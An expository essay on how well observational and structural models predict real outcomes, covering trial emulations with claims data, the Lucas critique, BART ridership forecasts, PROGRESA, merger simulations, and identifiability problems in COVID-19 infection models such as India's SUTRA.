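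*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the RCT-DUPLICATE project's attempts to reproduce 32 drug trials using three American insurance claims databases. For each trial, the team matched people starting one drug with people starting another, using propensity scores built from more than 100 characteristics, and registered a protocol before looking at any outcomes by treatment. They chose trials that the databases seemed able to imitate, so the project shows what the method can do in favourable conditions.

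The correlation between the trials' results and the emulations' results was 0.82. The emulation and the trial led to the same conclusion about statistical significance in 75% of cases, including the 19% of cases that met only a looser version of this standard. In 66% of cases, the emulation's estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval. Even two equally precise, unbiased trials of the same drug would meet this last standard only about 83% of the time.

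Wang and Schneeweiss then separated the 16 trials whose design they had imitated closely from the 16 where the claims data lacked some important feature. The correlation was 0.93 in the close group and 0.53 in the other, but they made this division after the fact. Removing one or two outlying trials moves the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. On average the emulations' estimates were neither too high nor too low, but the difference for a single drug could be large. By the project's limits of agreement, if a trial found a hazard ratio of 0.85, the emulation might give anything from about 0.58 to 1.25.

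Adjustment brought some estimates close to the trial result, but not others. For the diabetes drug tested in LEADER, the raw claims gave a hazard ratio of 0.57 and matching brought it to 0.82, close to the trial's 0.87. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the trial found a clear benefit (0.85) and the emulation a clear harm (1.13). Patients in that trial had to give up their existing maintenance treatment when they were assigned a new one. This may itself have caused flare-ups, and the claims contain no equivalent, so some of the disagreement may reflect a difference in the question studied rather than an error in the emulation. In another diabetes trial, SAVOR-TIMI, the emulation found a benefit (0.81) where the trial had found none (1.00). Because claims contain no placebo, the team had used a much cheaper class of drugs in its place, and they expected the users'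 incomes to differ in ways the records don't show. The emulation of ONTARGET, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, counted as a close imitation but still gave 0.83 where the trial had found 1.01.

The team also ran a check similar to a placebo test. They estimated 35 effects on other outcomes for which the expected result was already known, such as no effect of a drug on pneumonia, and 83% came out as expected. The check did not predict which emulations would succeed. Five of the six emulations that failed the check agreed strongly with their trials, while the emulation of IMPACT, which disagreed most with its trial, passed. A check of this kind can detect some confounding but not a difference in design between an emulation and its trial.

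In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, including most of RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. In 79% of pairs the difference was small enough to be sampling error, though small studies with wide confidence intervals meet this standard easily. The design features they examined explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration, and every emulation came after the trial it imitated, so researchers may have been more likely to publish emulations that agreed with the trial.

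### When the two have agreed

Some reviews have found that observational studies and randomised trials give similar results on average. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* describes a review of 99 studies on five clinical topics, in which John Concato and colleagues found the average results of the two kinds of study "remarkably similar". Wang, Tang and colleagues cite a larger review by Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues, in which the results differed by an average factor of 1.08, with an interval of 0.96 to 1.22. Wang, Tang and colleagues also describe a Swedish registry study in which conventional analyses gave the opposite result to a trial, while explicitly emulating the trial with the same registry recovered the trial's result.

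However, averages can hide large errors in both directions, and sceptics have evidence from a harder test. Lars Hemkens and colleagues looked only at observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that, in 16 comparisons, these studies markedly overestimated the treatments' effect on mortality, with a ratio of 1.31 (1.03 to 1.65). Sixteen comparisons is a small number, but they match the situation of anyone who needs an observational estimate because no trial exists.

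Observational estimates have agreed best with randomised trials when the analyst compares people starting one drug with similar people starting another, and when the records contain the start of treatment, the outcome and the main reasons for prescribing. They have agreed least when treated people differ from everyone else in ways that nobody recorded, as in LaLonde's data, or when the records leave out part of what the trial did. A long history of earlier outcomes also helps. Imbens and Xu reanalysed a study of lottery winners with six years of earnings from before the win, and the analysis passed its placebo tests, although no trial exists to confirm the result.

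RCT-DUPLICATE also predicted the results of two trials that were still running when the team registered its analyses. For CAROLINA, a diabetes trial, the emulation gave a hazard ratio of 0.91, and the trial later found 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, which compared treatments for prostate cancer, the emulation gave 1.35 and the trial found 1.28, but the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have been consistent with it.

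## Economic models tested by changes of policy

A government usually cannot run a randomised trial of inflation or a new railway, but when it changes inflation or builds the railway, economists can compare the results with their models' predictions. This is a harder test than forecasting next year under the old policy, because a new policy can change the behaviour that the model describes.

### A trade-off that disappears when policy relies on it

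The large forecasting models of the 1960s and 1970s contained a Phillips curve, a relation in which unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. In simulations, a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) used a small model to show how such a relation could fit past data even if permanently higher inflation would not permanently lower unemployment.

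In his model, each seller sees the price of their own good but not the general price level. A higher price may mean that demand for the good has risen, which is a reason to produce more, or that all prices are rising, which is not. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the general price level around what sellers expected, and $\tau^2$ the variance of individual prices around the general level. The seller's best guess is that a share

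$$\theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

of any surprise in their price is specific to their own market. If sellers raise output by $\beta$% for each 1% by which their price seems to have risen relative to others, total output departs from its trend by $\theta\beta$ times the difference between actual and expected inflation.

For a worked example, suppose $\sigma^2 = \tau^2$, so that $\theta = \tfrac12$, and let $\beta = 2$. Suppose also that 1% of extra output lowers unemployment by half a point from a normal rate of 5%. With inflation $\pi$ and expected inflation $\pi^e$, unemployment is

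$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e).$$

If inflation has averaged 2% for years and sellers expect 2%, the data follow the line $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$. A government that wants 3% unemployment will conclude that it needs 6% inflation. At first this works, because sellers still expect 2%. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% and the line becomes $u = 8 - 0.5\pi$. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that $\sigma^2$ triples, $\theta$ falls to $\tfrac14$ and the line flattens to $u = 6.5 - 0.25\pi$.

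Lucas reported that Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the later shift in the curve. Keynesian economists doubted that changes in expectations explained much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

The line in this example describes the old regime perfectly, so it is not misspecified in the usual sense. Lucas said his criticism concerned the difference between the true structure before a policy change and the true structure after it. Better data from the old regime would therefore not have helped.

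He also explained why the forecasting models had done well. When a model's recent errors were all in the same direction, forecasters shifted the intercept to correct them. This correction works if the parameters drift slowly. Because of it, accurate short-term forecasts are not evidence that the model can predict the long-run effect of a policy.

Expectations can also greatly change the effect of a tax. Economists had estimated how much a tax credit for investment would increase firms' spending on equipment, implicitly assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. A temporary credit gives firms another reason to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that typically lasts one year and then stays off for five would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one. He expected a smaller ratio in a model with more realistic delays, because he had assumed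 that firms adjust fully within a year.

### Two theories that fit the same history

Now suppose that inflation persists, so that each year's rate is on average 1 point plus half the previous year's. Sellers who know this expect $1 + 0.5\pi_{t-1}$, and unemployment is

$$u_t = 5.5 - 0.5\,\pi_t + 0.25\,\pi_{t-1}.$$

A rival economist believes that sellers never forecast anything, and that unemployment responds to this year's and last year's inflation with these fixed coefficients. The two theories give the same distribution of the data but different results for a policy of permanent 6% inflation. Unemployment ends up at 5% under the theory with expectations and at $5.5 - 3 + 1.5 = 4\%$ under the rival theory.

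Thomas Sargent's *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975; journal version 1976) showed that this problem is general. Data from a single policy regime can be equally consistent with a theory in which only surprises affect output and one in which expected policy affects it too. Economists had been testing the first kind of theory by checking whether the coefficients on current and past inflation summed to zero. In the example they sum to −0.25, so the test would reject the theory even if it were true.

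A change of regime can distinguish between the two theories. If inflation no longer persisted from year to year and instead varied randomly around 2%, the coefficient on last year's inflation would fall to zero under the theory with expectations and stay at 0.25 under the other theory. The comparison works only if sellers have learned the new pattern and nothing else has changed.

### Modelling the people who choose

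Lucas's remedy was to model how people's decisions depend on the policy they face. Economists using such a structural model hold preferences and technology fixed and work out from them what people would do under new rules.

Discrete-choice models apply the idea to choices between separate options, such as a car and a bus. Each option $j$ has a utility $V_j$ that depends on recorded features like cost and time, plus a random part for everything else. If the random parts are independent and have a particular bell-like distribution, the probability of choosing $j$ is

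$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

This is the **multinomial logit** model. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, Train (1977) fitted one to the commutes of 771 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The coefficient on cost, measured in minutes of the person's wage, was −0.0284, and that on walking time was −0.0689 per minute. The ratio of the coefficients implies that a minute of walking was as unwelcome as paying 2.43 minutes' wages.

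To predict demand for a new option, the modeller calculates its utility from its fare and journey time and adds it to the sum. But the formula makes the ratio of any two options' probabilities independent of the other options, which can be wrong. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city adds an identical blue bus, the model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. Half would probably still drive, and the rest would split between the two buses.

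The random part also absorbs influences that nobody recorded, such as the hot weather in Steinhardt's example of drink purchases. Suppose a buyer values iced tea 2 units of utility more than hot tea on hot days and 2 units less on cool days, and each extra dollar on the price of iced tea takes away 1 unit. If the shop charges a dollar extra for iced tea on hot days, the buyer chooses it 73% of the time on hot days and 12% on cool days.

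An analyst who has the prices but not the temperatures finds that people buy more iced tea when it costs more. The fitted utility difference is −2 plus 3 for every extra dollar. This matches both percentages exactly but implies that buyers enjoy paying more. The predictions remain correct as long as the shop keeps its pricing habit. If it charges the extra dollar on a cool day, the model predicts that 73% will choose iced tea, but only 5% will.

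Random pricing would correct the sign of the estimated price effect but not the estimated preferences. With equal numbers of hot and cool days, the buyer would choose iced tea 50% of the time at the normal price and 39% at the higher one. The model fits these figures with a price coefficient of −0.45 instead of the true −1 and no preference between the drinks. It describes a nearly indifferent person who chooses erratically, but the real buyer has strong preferences that depend on the weather. In a heatwave at the normal price, the model predicts that the buyer will choose iced tea 50% of the time, when the true figure is 88%. Steinhardt's more serious example is timber auctions, where economists infer what bidders think the timber is worth to predict their bids under different auction rules.

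### A forecast for a railway

The opening of San Francisco's BART railway tested the logit model. Daniel McFadden, who developed the model, surveyed travellers before the railway was fully in service and interviewed them again in 1975. He recalls in Access Magazine that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15% of work trips, while his team forecast 6.3%. The actual share was 6.2%. McFadden adds that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses.

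Kenneth Train, who worked on the same forecasting project, published the detailed results. He used the model fitted before BART to predict how people in a later sample would travel.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
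| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |

The model predicted a total share of 12.3% for BART, but the actual share was 6.8%. Train then removed walking to BART from the model's options, along with the four people in the sample who did it. The predicted share for the other two BART options became 6.3%, compared with an actual 6.2%. McFadden gives the same two figures. If they come from this calculation, the famous forecast leaves out the option the model got most wrong, and Train chose to leave it out after seeing the results.

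To test whether the red-bus problem had caused the error, Train tried two models in which people first choose between car, carpool and public transport and then choose a particular service. These still overpredicted public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original, so the red-bus problem was at most a small part of the explanation. He then fitted a model to data from after BART opened, which showed that people disliked walking to BART for reasons that none of the recorded features captured. His walking times for 1975 were also probably too short, because they came from a planned 1980 network with many more bus routes.

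Much of the failure therefore came from an influence that the model left out. Researchers could not have found it in data from before BART, because nobody could yet walk to a BART station.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families if their children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 320 of 506 rural villages to the programme and kept the other 186 as controls. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tried to predict the programme's effect with a model fitted only to families who had received no subsidy, using data from the control villages and from the treated villages before payments started.

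In their model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. No family in the data had faced a subsidy, but children's wages varied, and a wage is what a family gives up when a child attends school. Suppose the parents earn $y$, the child could earn $w$, and the subsidy is $s$. The family has $y+s$ to spend if the child goes to school and $y+w$ if the child works. Since

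$$y + w = (y+s) + (w-s),$$

the family faces the same choice as one without a subsidy whose parents earn $y+s$ and whose child could earn $w-s$. The model can therefore learn about subsidies from differences in wages and incomes, provided that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of the child's wages.

The table gives results for children aged 12 to 15. The predicted effects depend on which group of unsubsidised children Todd and Wolpin started from, and the experimental effects depend on how they compared the villages.

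| | Predicted | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Girls' attendance with the subsidy | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Boys' attendance with the subsidy | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Effect on girls, in percentage points | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Effect on boys, in percentage points | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |

The model predicted boys' attendance to within a percentage point because it overestimated the subsidy's effect but underestimated attendance without the subsidy, and the two errors offset each other. In another of Todd and Wolpin's calculations, for the boys who received the subsidy in 1998, the model attributes 12.1 points of their attendance to it, which implies that only 65.0% would have attended otherwise. By comparison, 72.5% of boys in the control villages attended.

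The experiment is not precise enough to settle the matter for boys. With 262 boys in the treated group and 182 in the control group, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, even before allowing for similarities within villages. Todd and Wolpin studied only landless families, and they note that the experiment's effects for boys in the full sample were larger and close to those for girls. The model did worse for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It predicted that 66.7% of the boys in this group would attend school, and 58.3% did.

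Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, fitted a different model that also used data from the treated villages, which let them estimate the effects of the grant and of wages separately. They found that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in children's wages would. This casts doubt on the assumption that parents respond to the grant and to an equal wage cut in the same way, which Todd and Wolpin could not test without data on subsidised families.

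### Prices after mergers

Competition authorities use structural models to predict whether a merger will raise prices. The usual merger simulation starts from estimates of how buyers switch between brands. It infers the firms' hidden costs by assuming that each firm sets the most profitable price given its rivals' prices. It then recalculates the most profitable prices with the merging brands under one owner.

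Suppose two brands each sell $10 - 2p + 0.5p'$ units, where $p$ is the brand's own price and $p'$ is its rival's. Both charge \$4 and sell 4 units. If the firms compete, \$4 maximizes each firm's profit only when a unit costs \$2 to make, and a merger would raise the price by 8%, to \$4.33. If they already tacitly cooperate, \$4 maximizes their joint profit only when a unit costs \$1.33, and a merger would not change the price. The sales data are the same in both cases, so the predicted effect of a merger depends on an assumption about how the firms behave.

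Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2009), in *Generating Evidence to Guide Merger Enforcement*, complained that authorities had remarkably little evidence about how past mergers had affected prices. Weinberg and Hosken (2013), in *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations*, tested simulations on two mergers, one between the motor-oil brands Pennzoil and Quaker State and the other between the syrup brands Log Cabin and Mrs. Butterworth. They found that one merger had raised prices moderately and the other had left them essentially unchanged. They ran the simulations with several models of demand, and some of the predictions came close to the measured changes.

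*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 101 mergers of makers of packaged consumer goods. The simulated price increases were typically larger than the real ones, but the simulations identified the mergers with large price increases better than simpler screening rules did. The sample contains only mergers that went ahead. If authorities tend to block the most harmful mergers, or if firms tend to complete mergers that cut their costs, the simulations may overpredict price increases by more in this sample than they would across all proposed mergers.

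### Structural models or natural experiments

Many economists distrust structural models. They prefer natural experiments, in which a policy changes for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as when one state passes a new law and its neighbour does not. LaLonde's results on job training strengthened this preference. In macroeconomics, Sims (1980) described deep scepticism about large structural models, even though they were successful by some criteria. He did not find their identifying assumptions credible, and proposed models with far fewer restrictions.

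In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that empirical economics had become more credible because of better research designs rather than more elaborate models. It is much easier for a reader to judge whether two states are comparable than to see which of a structural model's many assumptions produced its answer. For mergers, they recommended measuring how prices changed after similar mergers in the past. Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied that the next merger may differ from earlier ones, and that applying past results to it requires a model, whether or not the economist writes it down.

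Todd and Wolpin defend structural models in a similar way. They accept that these models need assumptions that theory does not supply, and that researchers often revise a model until it fits, which weakens any test on the same data. But they point out that economists without a structural model also try several specifications, and also need assumptions to predict the effect of a policy outside the range already tried.

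For a policy that has already taken effect, a good natural experiment is usually more trustworthy because it needs fewer assumptions. But its result may not apply to a different policy. In Lucas's example, even a perfect measurement of a permanent tax credit's effect would badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

When a policy is new, the realistic alternative to a structural model is often a simpler model rather than an experiment. Todd and Wolpin describe a firm that offered its older workers a bonus to retire in 1982. A structural model fitted to earlier data predicted the workers' response better than a standard statistical model did. In a study of young men's careers, a structural model predicted white-collar employment better than a simpler model did, but blue-collar employment worse.

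Todd and Wolpin also used their model to look for a better subsidy. They estimated that paying families only for grades 6 to 9, at 1.43 times the original rate, would raise girls' average schooling from 6.83 years under the original scheme to 6.97, and would cost slightly less (25,193 pesos per family instead of 26,096). No village in the experiment had this schedule. Errors like the one for boys could easily account for such a small gain, so it would be sensible for a government to try both schedules in some villages before switching.

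## COVID-19 models and the number of people infected

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments needed to know how many people had already caught the virus, because this largely determined how many more could die. Health services recorded positive tests and deaths but missed most infections. Modellers therefore estimated total infections from these records, but models that fitted the same data gave very different totals. Antibody surveys later measured the total fairly directly, whereas economists can rarely measure preferences or costs that way.

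### The SIR model

The **SIR model** divides a population into people who are susceptible to infection ($S$), infectious ($I$) and removed ($R$), meaning recovered or dead. As shares of the population, these change according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta SI, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta SI - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $1/\gamma$ is the average time a person is infectious. The **basic reproduction number**, $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$, is the average number of people an infectious person infects when everyone is susceptible. Infections stop growing once $S$ falls to $1/R_0$. The immune share at that point, $1 - 1/R_0$, is the **herd immunity threshold**, which is 50% if $R_0 = 2$.

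Two more quantities connect the model to the records. The **reporting fraction** is the share of infections that appear in the case counts, and the **infection fatality rate** is the share of infected people who die.

Suppose a city of two million has had 1,000 deaths. If we ignore the delay between infection and death, a fatality rate of 1% means that 100,000 people, or 5% of the city, have caught the virus, while a rate of 0.1% means that a million, or 50%, have. If $R_0 = 2$ and nobody changes their behaviour, about 80% of the city will eventually catch it, so the final death toll will be about 16,000 at the 1% rate and 1,600 at the 0.1% rate.

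Early death counts fit both cases equally well. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow at the constant rate $\beta - \gamma$. If that is 0.2 per day, deaths double every three and a half days at either fatality rate, and the epidemic with the lower fatality rate produces the same death curve if it began about 12 days earlier. When 20 people have died, 0.1% of the city has been infected in one case and 1% in the other, and even 1% is too few to slow the spread noticeably. The curves separate later, as immunity builds up, but deaths trail infections by weeks. Lockdowns and caution also slow the growth in deaths, so modellers have to separate their effects from those of immunity.

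Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues used the SIR model of epidemics as a simple example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Early counts of infected people determine the difference between the transmission rate $\beta$ and the recovery rate $\gamma$, but not the two rates separately. Two pairs of rates fitted their early data equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and an arbitrary starting value for the infectious period influenced which pair the fitting procedure found. For example, with growth of 0.2 per day and an infectious period of 2 days, $R_0$ is 1.4 and at most 4.5% of people are infectious at once. With the same growth and an infectious period of 20 days, $R_0$ is 5 and the peak is 48%. Clinical data on how long patients stay infectious would rule out at least one of these periods.

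### Transmission, under-reporting and prior immunity

Even the complete case curve of a finished epidemic may not be enough, as Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, proved. Let $p$ be the reporting fraction, $\pi$ the share of people who were immune at the start, and $C$ the reported cases so far as a share of the population. The outbreak has then infected a share $C/p$, which leaves $1 - \pi - C/p$ susceptible. The number of reported infectious people, $I_r$, follows

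$$\frac{dI_r}{dt} = \Big[\beta(1-\pi) - \frac{\beta}{p}\,C - \gamma\Big] I_r.$$

The three unknowns, $\beta$, $\pi$ and $p$, affect the case curve only through $\beta(1-\pi)$ and $\beta/p$. So even if $\gamma$ is known, perfect case data give only two equations for three unknowns.

In the paper's main example, $R_0$ is 1.9, 40% of infections are reported and 30% of people start out immune. Under the paper's two conditions, an $R_0$ of 1.33 with 28% reporting and no prior immunity gives exactly the same curve of reported cases. (The paper prints 1.14 and 24% for this alternative, but those values do not satisfy its conditions.) The outbreak infects about 32% of the population in the first version and 45% in the second.

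If modellers know any one of the three quantities, they can calculate the other two. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks among 10,000 people and tried two surveys of 1,000 people each. A survey of immunity before the outbreak gave estimates of $R_0$ that averaged 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.09. A survey at the peak, to find what share of infectious people had been reported, gave estimates that averaged 1.82, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The second survey was less precise because few people in the sample were infectious then. Both calculations assume that the reporting fraction stays constant. If it changes, modellers would probably need several surveys.

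For a new virus, a modeller might assume that nobody was immune at the start. The case curve then identifies $\beta$ and $p$, but only if it bends because people have become immune rather than because they have started staying at home.

### Forty fits to the Italian epidemic

In larger models, the data may determine the parameters in principle but hardly constrain them in practice. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) fitted a model with nine groups of people to Italy's official figures, which covered four of the groups: people isolating at home, hospital patients, detected cases who had recovered, and the dead. There were no data for the other five, which included undetected cases with and without symptoms. The researchers ran the fit 500 times from different starting values and kept the 40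 results with an error of at most about 1.4%. All 40 matched the four recorded curves very well but gave widely different estimates for the unrecorded groups. Gallo and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty about asymptomatic infections made it questionable to use the model to choose policies.

They also tested a simpler model on simulated data, where they knew the true number of asymptomatic infections. Least-squares fits matched the recorded curves but substantially overestimated new asymptomatic infections. A Bayesian fit with flat priors also matched them but largely underestimated new asymptomatic infections. In this example, a small parameter change in the direction the data constrain least moves the hidden curves about 28 times as much as the recorded ones. Gallo and colleagues proved that recording one more variable either reduces the hidden variables' sensitivity to errors in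 the recorded ones or leaves it unchanged. Taking parameters from medical studies also helps, though those studies may not exist early in an epidemic.

### Low fatality rates and early herd immunity

In March 2020, José Lourenço, Sunetra Gupta and colleagues at the University of Oxford fitted an SIR model to the first weeks of deaths in Britain and Italy. They treated the share of people vulnerable to severe disease as unknown. If it was only about one in a thousand, the deaths implied that 68% of the British population had caught the virus by 19 March, while a larger share implied fewer infections. Newspapers reported that half the country might already have had the virus, but the researchers mainly recommended large antibody surveys to settle the question. That summer, the REACT-2 survey of about 100,000 adults in England estimated that 6% had antibodies. For the 68% figure to be right,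 more than nine in ten infected people would have had to test negative.

Unequal susceptibility can make a low fatality rate look plausible for longer. In the model of Neipel, Bauermann and colleagues (2020), in *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves*, the people who catch the virus most easily tend to catch it first, so the average susceptibility of those who remain falls quickly. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how unequal people are, with smaller values meaning more inequality, and the herd immunity threshold becomes

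$$1 - R_0^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $R_0 = 2.5$, the threshold is 60% if everyone is equally susceptible but only 8% if $\alpha = 0.1$.

This model fitted deaths over time in Germany surprisingly well without including any effect of lockdowns or caution. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the fit implied a fatality rate of 0.13%. But any $\alpha$ below about 0.2 fitted roughly as well, and each value implied a different fatality rate, because the number of infections can't be determined from deaths alone. The antibody studies then available narrowed the fatality rate only to between 0.04% and 0.65%.

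Neipel and colleagues then let the transmission rate change over time and built three scenarios that all followed the German data up to July 2020. By then, the country had reached 6–7% of the herd immunity level in one scenario, about 45% in another and about 95% in the third. These scenarios have very different implications for lifting restrictions. Germany's second wave, which began that autumn and killed far more people than the first, is strong evidence against the 95% scenario.

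### India's supermodel

On 1 June 2020, India's Department of Science and Technology appointed a committee to create a "national supermodel" of the epidemic, according to The Wire Science's *COVID-19 Has Peaked in India, Can Be Controlled By Early 2021* (2020). The engineer M. Vidyasagar chaired it, and the computer scientist Manindra Agrawal was a member. The committee reported on 18 October, about a month after daily cases peaked at about 98,000. It estimated that 380 million people, about 28% of the population, had already been infected. BloombergQuint's *India May Contain Virus Spread by February, Expert Panel Says* quoted the committee as saying, "If the model is correct, we may have reached herd immunity." The committee expected minimal symptomatic infections by the end of February 2021 if people kept up their precautions. DW quoted a forecast that active cases would fall from about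 800,000 to below 40,000 by then.

In an SIR model, a threshold of 28% means $R_0$ is about 1.4. That value describes a population living under restrictions, and the threshold rises when people return to normal life. The Pulitzer Center also noted that the model ignored regional differences, although most cases were in less than half of India's states.

The modellers' estimates of the share of people infected rose faster than the survey estimates did. Agrawal's October figures come from a Reuters interview reported by The Quint. The 60% figure comes from a later interview, reposted on a web forum as *India's inefficiency helped*, in which he said he expected no further national peak.

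| Date | Modellers' estimate | National antibody survey |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2020 | – | 0.73% |
| August–September 2020 | 28% (mid-September) | 6.6% |
| October 2020 | 30%, perhaps 50% by February | – |
| Late 2020 to January 2021 | 60% | about 22% |

The model known as SUTRA came slightly later, although journalists often use the name for the committee's work too. Vidyasagar's team developed it after the committee had finished, according to the notes to his lecture (Vidyasagar (2021), in *SUTRA*). Agrawal, Kanitkar and colleagues (2021), in *SUTRA*, divide people into susceptible, undetected, tested positive and removed. They add a detection rate $\epsilon$, the share of infections that tests find, and a "reach" $\rho$, the share of the population that the epidemic can currently get to. Their main equation can be written as

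$$N(t+1) = \tilde\beta\, T(t)\left(1 - \frac{C(t)}{\tilde\rho P}\right),$$

where $N$ is new detected cases, $T$ active detected cases, $C$ all detected cases so far and $P$ the population.

Simple regression on the case counts gives $\tilde\beta$, which is close to the transmission rate, and $\tilde\rho$, which is roughly the product $\epsilon\rho$. Finding one infection in 64 with a reach of 90% gives the same product as finding one in 32 with a reach of 45%, but implies twice as many infections. Agrawal and colleagues prove in the paper's 2022 version that infinitely many infection totals are consistent with any series of detected cases. To choose one, they either set $\epsilon$ so that the model matches an antibody survey or assume that the epidemic has reached everyone by some date.

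When new cases stop fitting the equation, the modellers begin a new "phase" and estimate the parameters again. For India they used 18 phases between March 2020 and June 2022, and the transmission rate varied between 0.16 and 3.45. The model matches the reported cases extremely well, but each phase has two fitted parameters plus a starting date and a transition period, so there are about 70 adjustable numbers. A close match to past waves is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict the next one. Critics complained that the team recalibrated the parameters whenever predictions failed, according to Civilsdaily, a website for candidates for India's civil service exams.

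The modellers do say that forecasts hold only while the parameters are stable, and some of their short-term forecasts did well. On 29 April 2021 they predicted that the second wave would peak between 4 and 8 May, and they list that wave's peak among their successes. Lucas described a similar record among economic forecasters, whose corrections kept short-term predictions accurate but did not make their models reliable for predicting the effects of a policy change.

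The forecast of a fading epidemic also looked right at first, since reported cases fell steadily until mid-February 2021. Late that month, Agrawal said the model suggested about 500,000 more cases over the next ten weeks, according to The Wire Science. By May, India was reporting more than 410,000 cases a day.

Agrawal, Vidyasagar and their co-author Madhuri Kanitkar then issued a statement through the science department. They said their models had predicted a second wave that would peak at about 100,000 cases a day in the third week of April, according to Udayavani's *Could not predict exact nature of 2nd wave*. They denied press reports that they had warned the government in March and been ignored. They explained that the wave's exact course was unpredictable because the virus's transmissibility kept changing, according to IndBiz's *Indian scientists explain limitations of mathematical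 model to predict trajectory of Covid-19*.

### How the 60% estimate may have arisen

Gautam Menon, a physicist who worked on a rival model, considers SUTRA's estimate of the share of people infected its main failure. He called the figure of more than 60% "clearly wrong" in Open Magazine's *‘Indian super model to predict Covid spread lacked clarity’*. In *‘SUTRA modellers’ claim of India reaching herd immunity last September was wrong’*, he told Varshney that it contradicted the national surveys.

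A likely source of the error is the date of the survey used for calibration. Civilsdaily reports that the modellers had relied on the first national survey, from May and June 2020. That survey estimated that 0.73% of the population, or about 10 million people, had been infected. India had reported between 100,000 and 200,000 cases for much of the survey, which implies 50 to 100 infections per reported case. By December, India had reported about 10 million cases. At 80 infections per reported case, some 800 million people, or 58% of the population, would have caught the virus.

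But testing had expanded greatly since May, so each reported case probably represented far fewer infections. The 2022 version of SUTRA uses a survey from December 2020 instead, which gives 32 infections per case. At that ratio, ten million cases correspond to 320 million infections, or 23% of the population. In the same version, the epidemic's reach in December is at most 45%, so the modellers' own later estimates rule out 60% of the population having been infected.

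### How far to trust the surveys

Errors in antibody surveys matter most when few people have been infected. Suppose a test detects 90% of past infections and wrongly gives a positive result for 0.5% of other people. If the true share is 0.3%, about 0.77% of people will test positive, and most of those results will be false. If the true share is 22%, false positives add only 0.4 percentage points. *Estimating the wave 1 and wave 2 infection fatality rates* lists only 4 positive samples among 1,193 people in Kerala's first survey. A model that multiplies such a small number by later case counts also multiplies the error in that number.

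Sampling can make a survey's estimate too high or too low. India's national surveys covered 70 of about 740 districts, and infection was much more common in cities than in the countryside. Surveys in Delhi, Mumbai and Pune estimated that over half of residents had been infected, and Menon thinks the many urban surveys may have given a misleading picture of the country. In October 2020, when his model's estimate was far above that of the surveys, Agrawal questioned their sampling, as reported in Scroll.in's *50% of Indians may have had infection by February, Centre’s panel estimates*. The 2022 paper warns mainly that surveys can overestimate the share of people infected, because uninfected people may avoid giving blood during a wave.

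Antibodies also take time to appear, and they can later fade below the level a test detects. If a fifth of infected people no longer test positive, a survey result of 22% means that 27.5% have been infected. For the true figure to be 60%, the survey must have missed nearly two in three infected people. For the committee's September estimate of 28% to be right, the second survey must have missed about three in four. Infections were near their peak then, so many infected people had not yet developed antibodies. This delay explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

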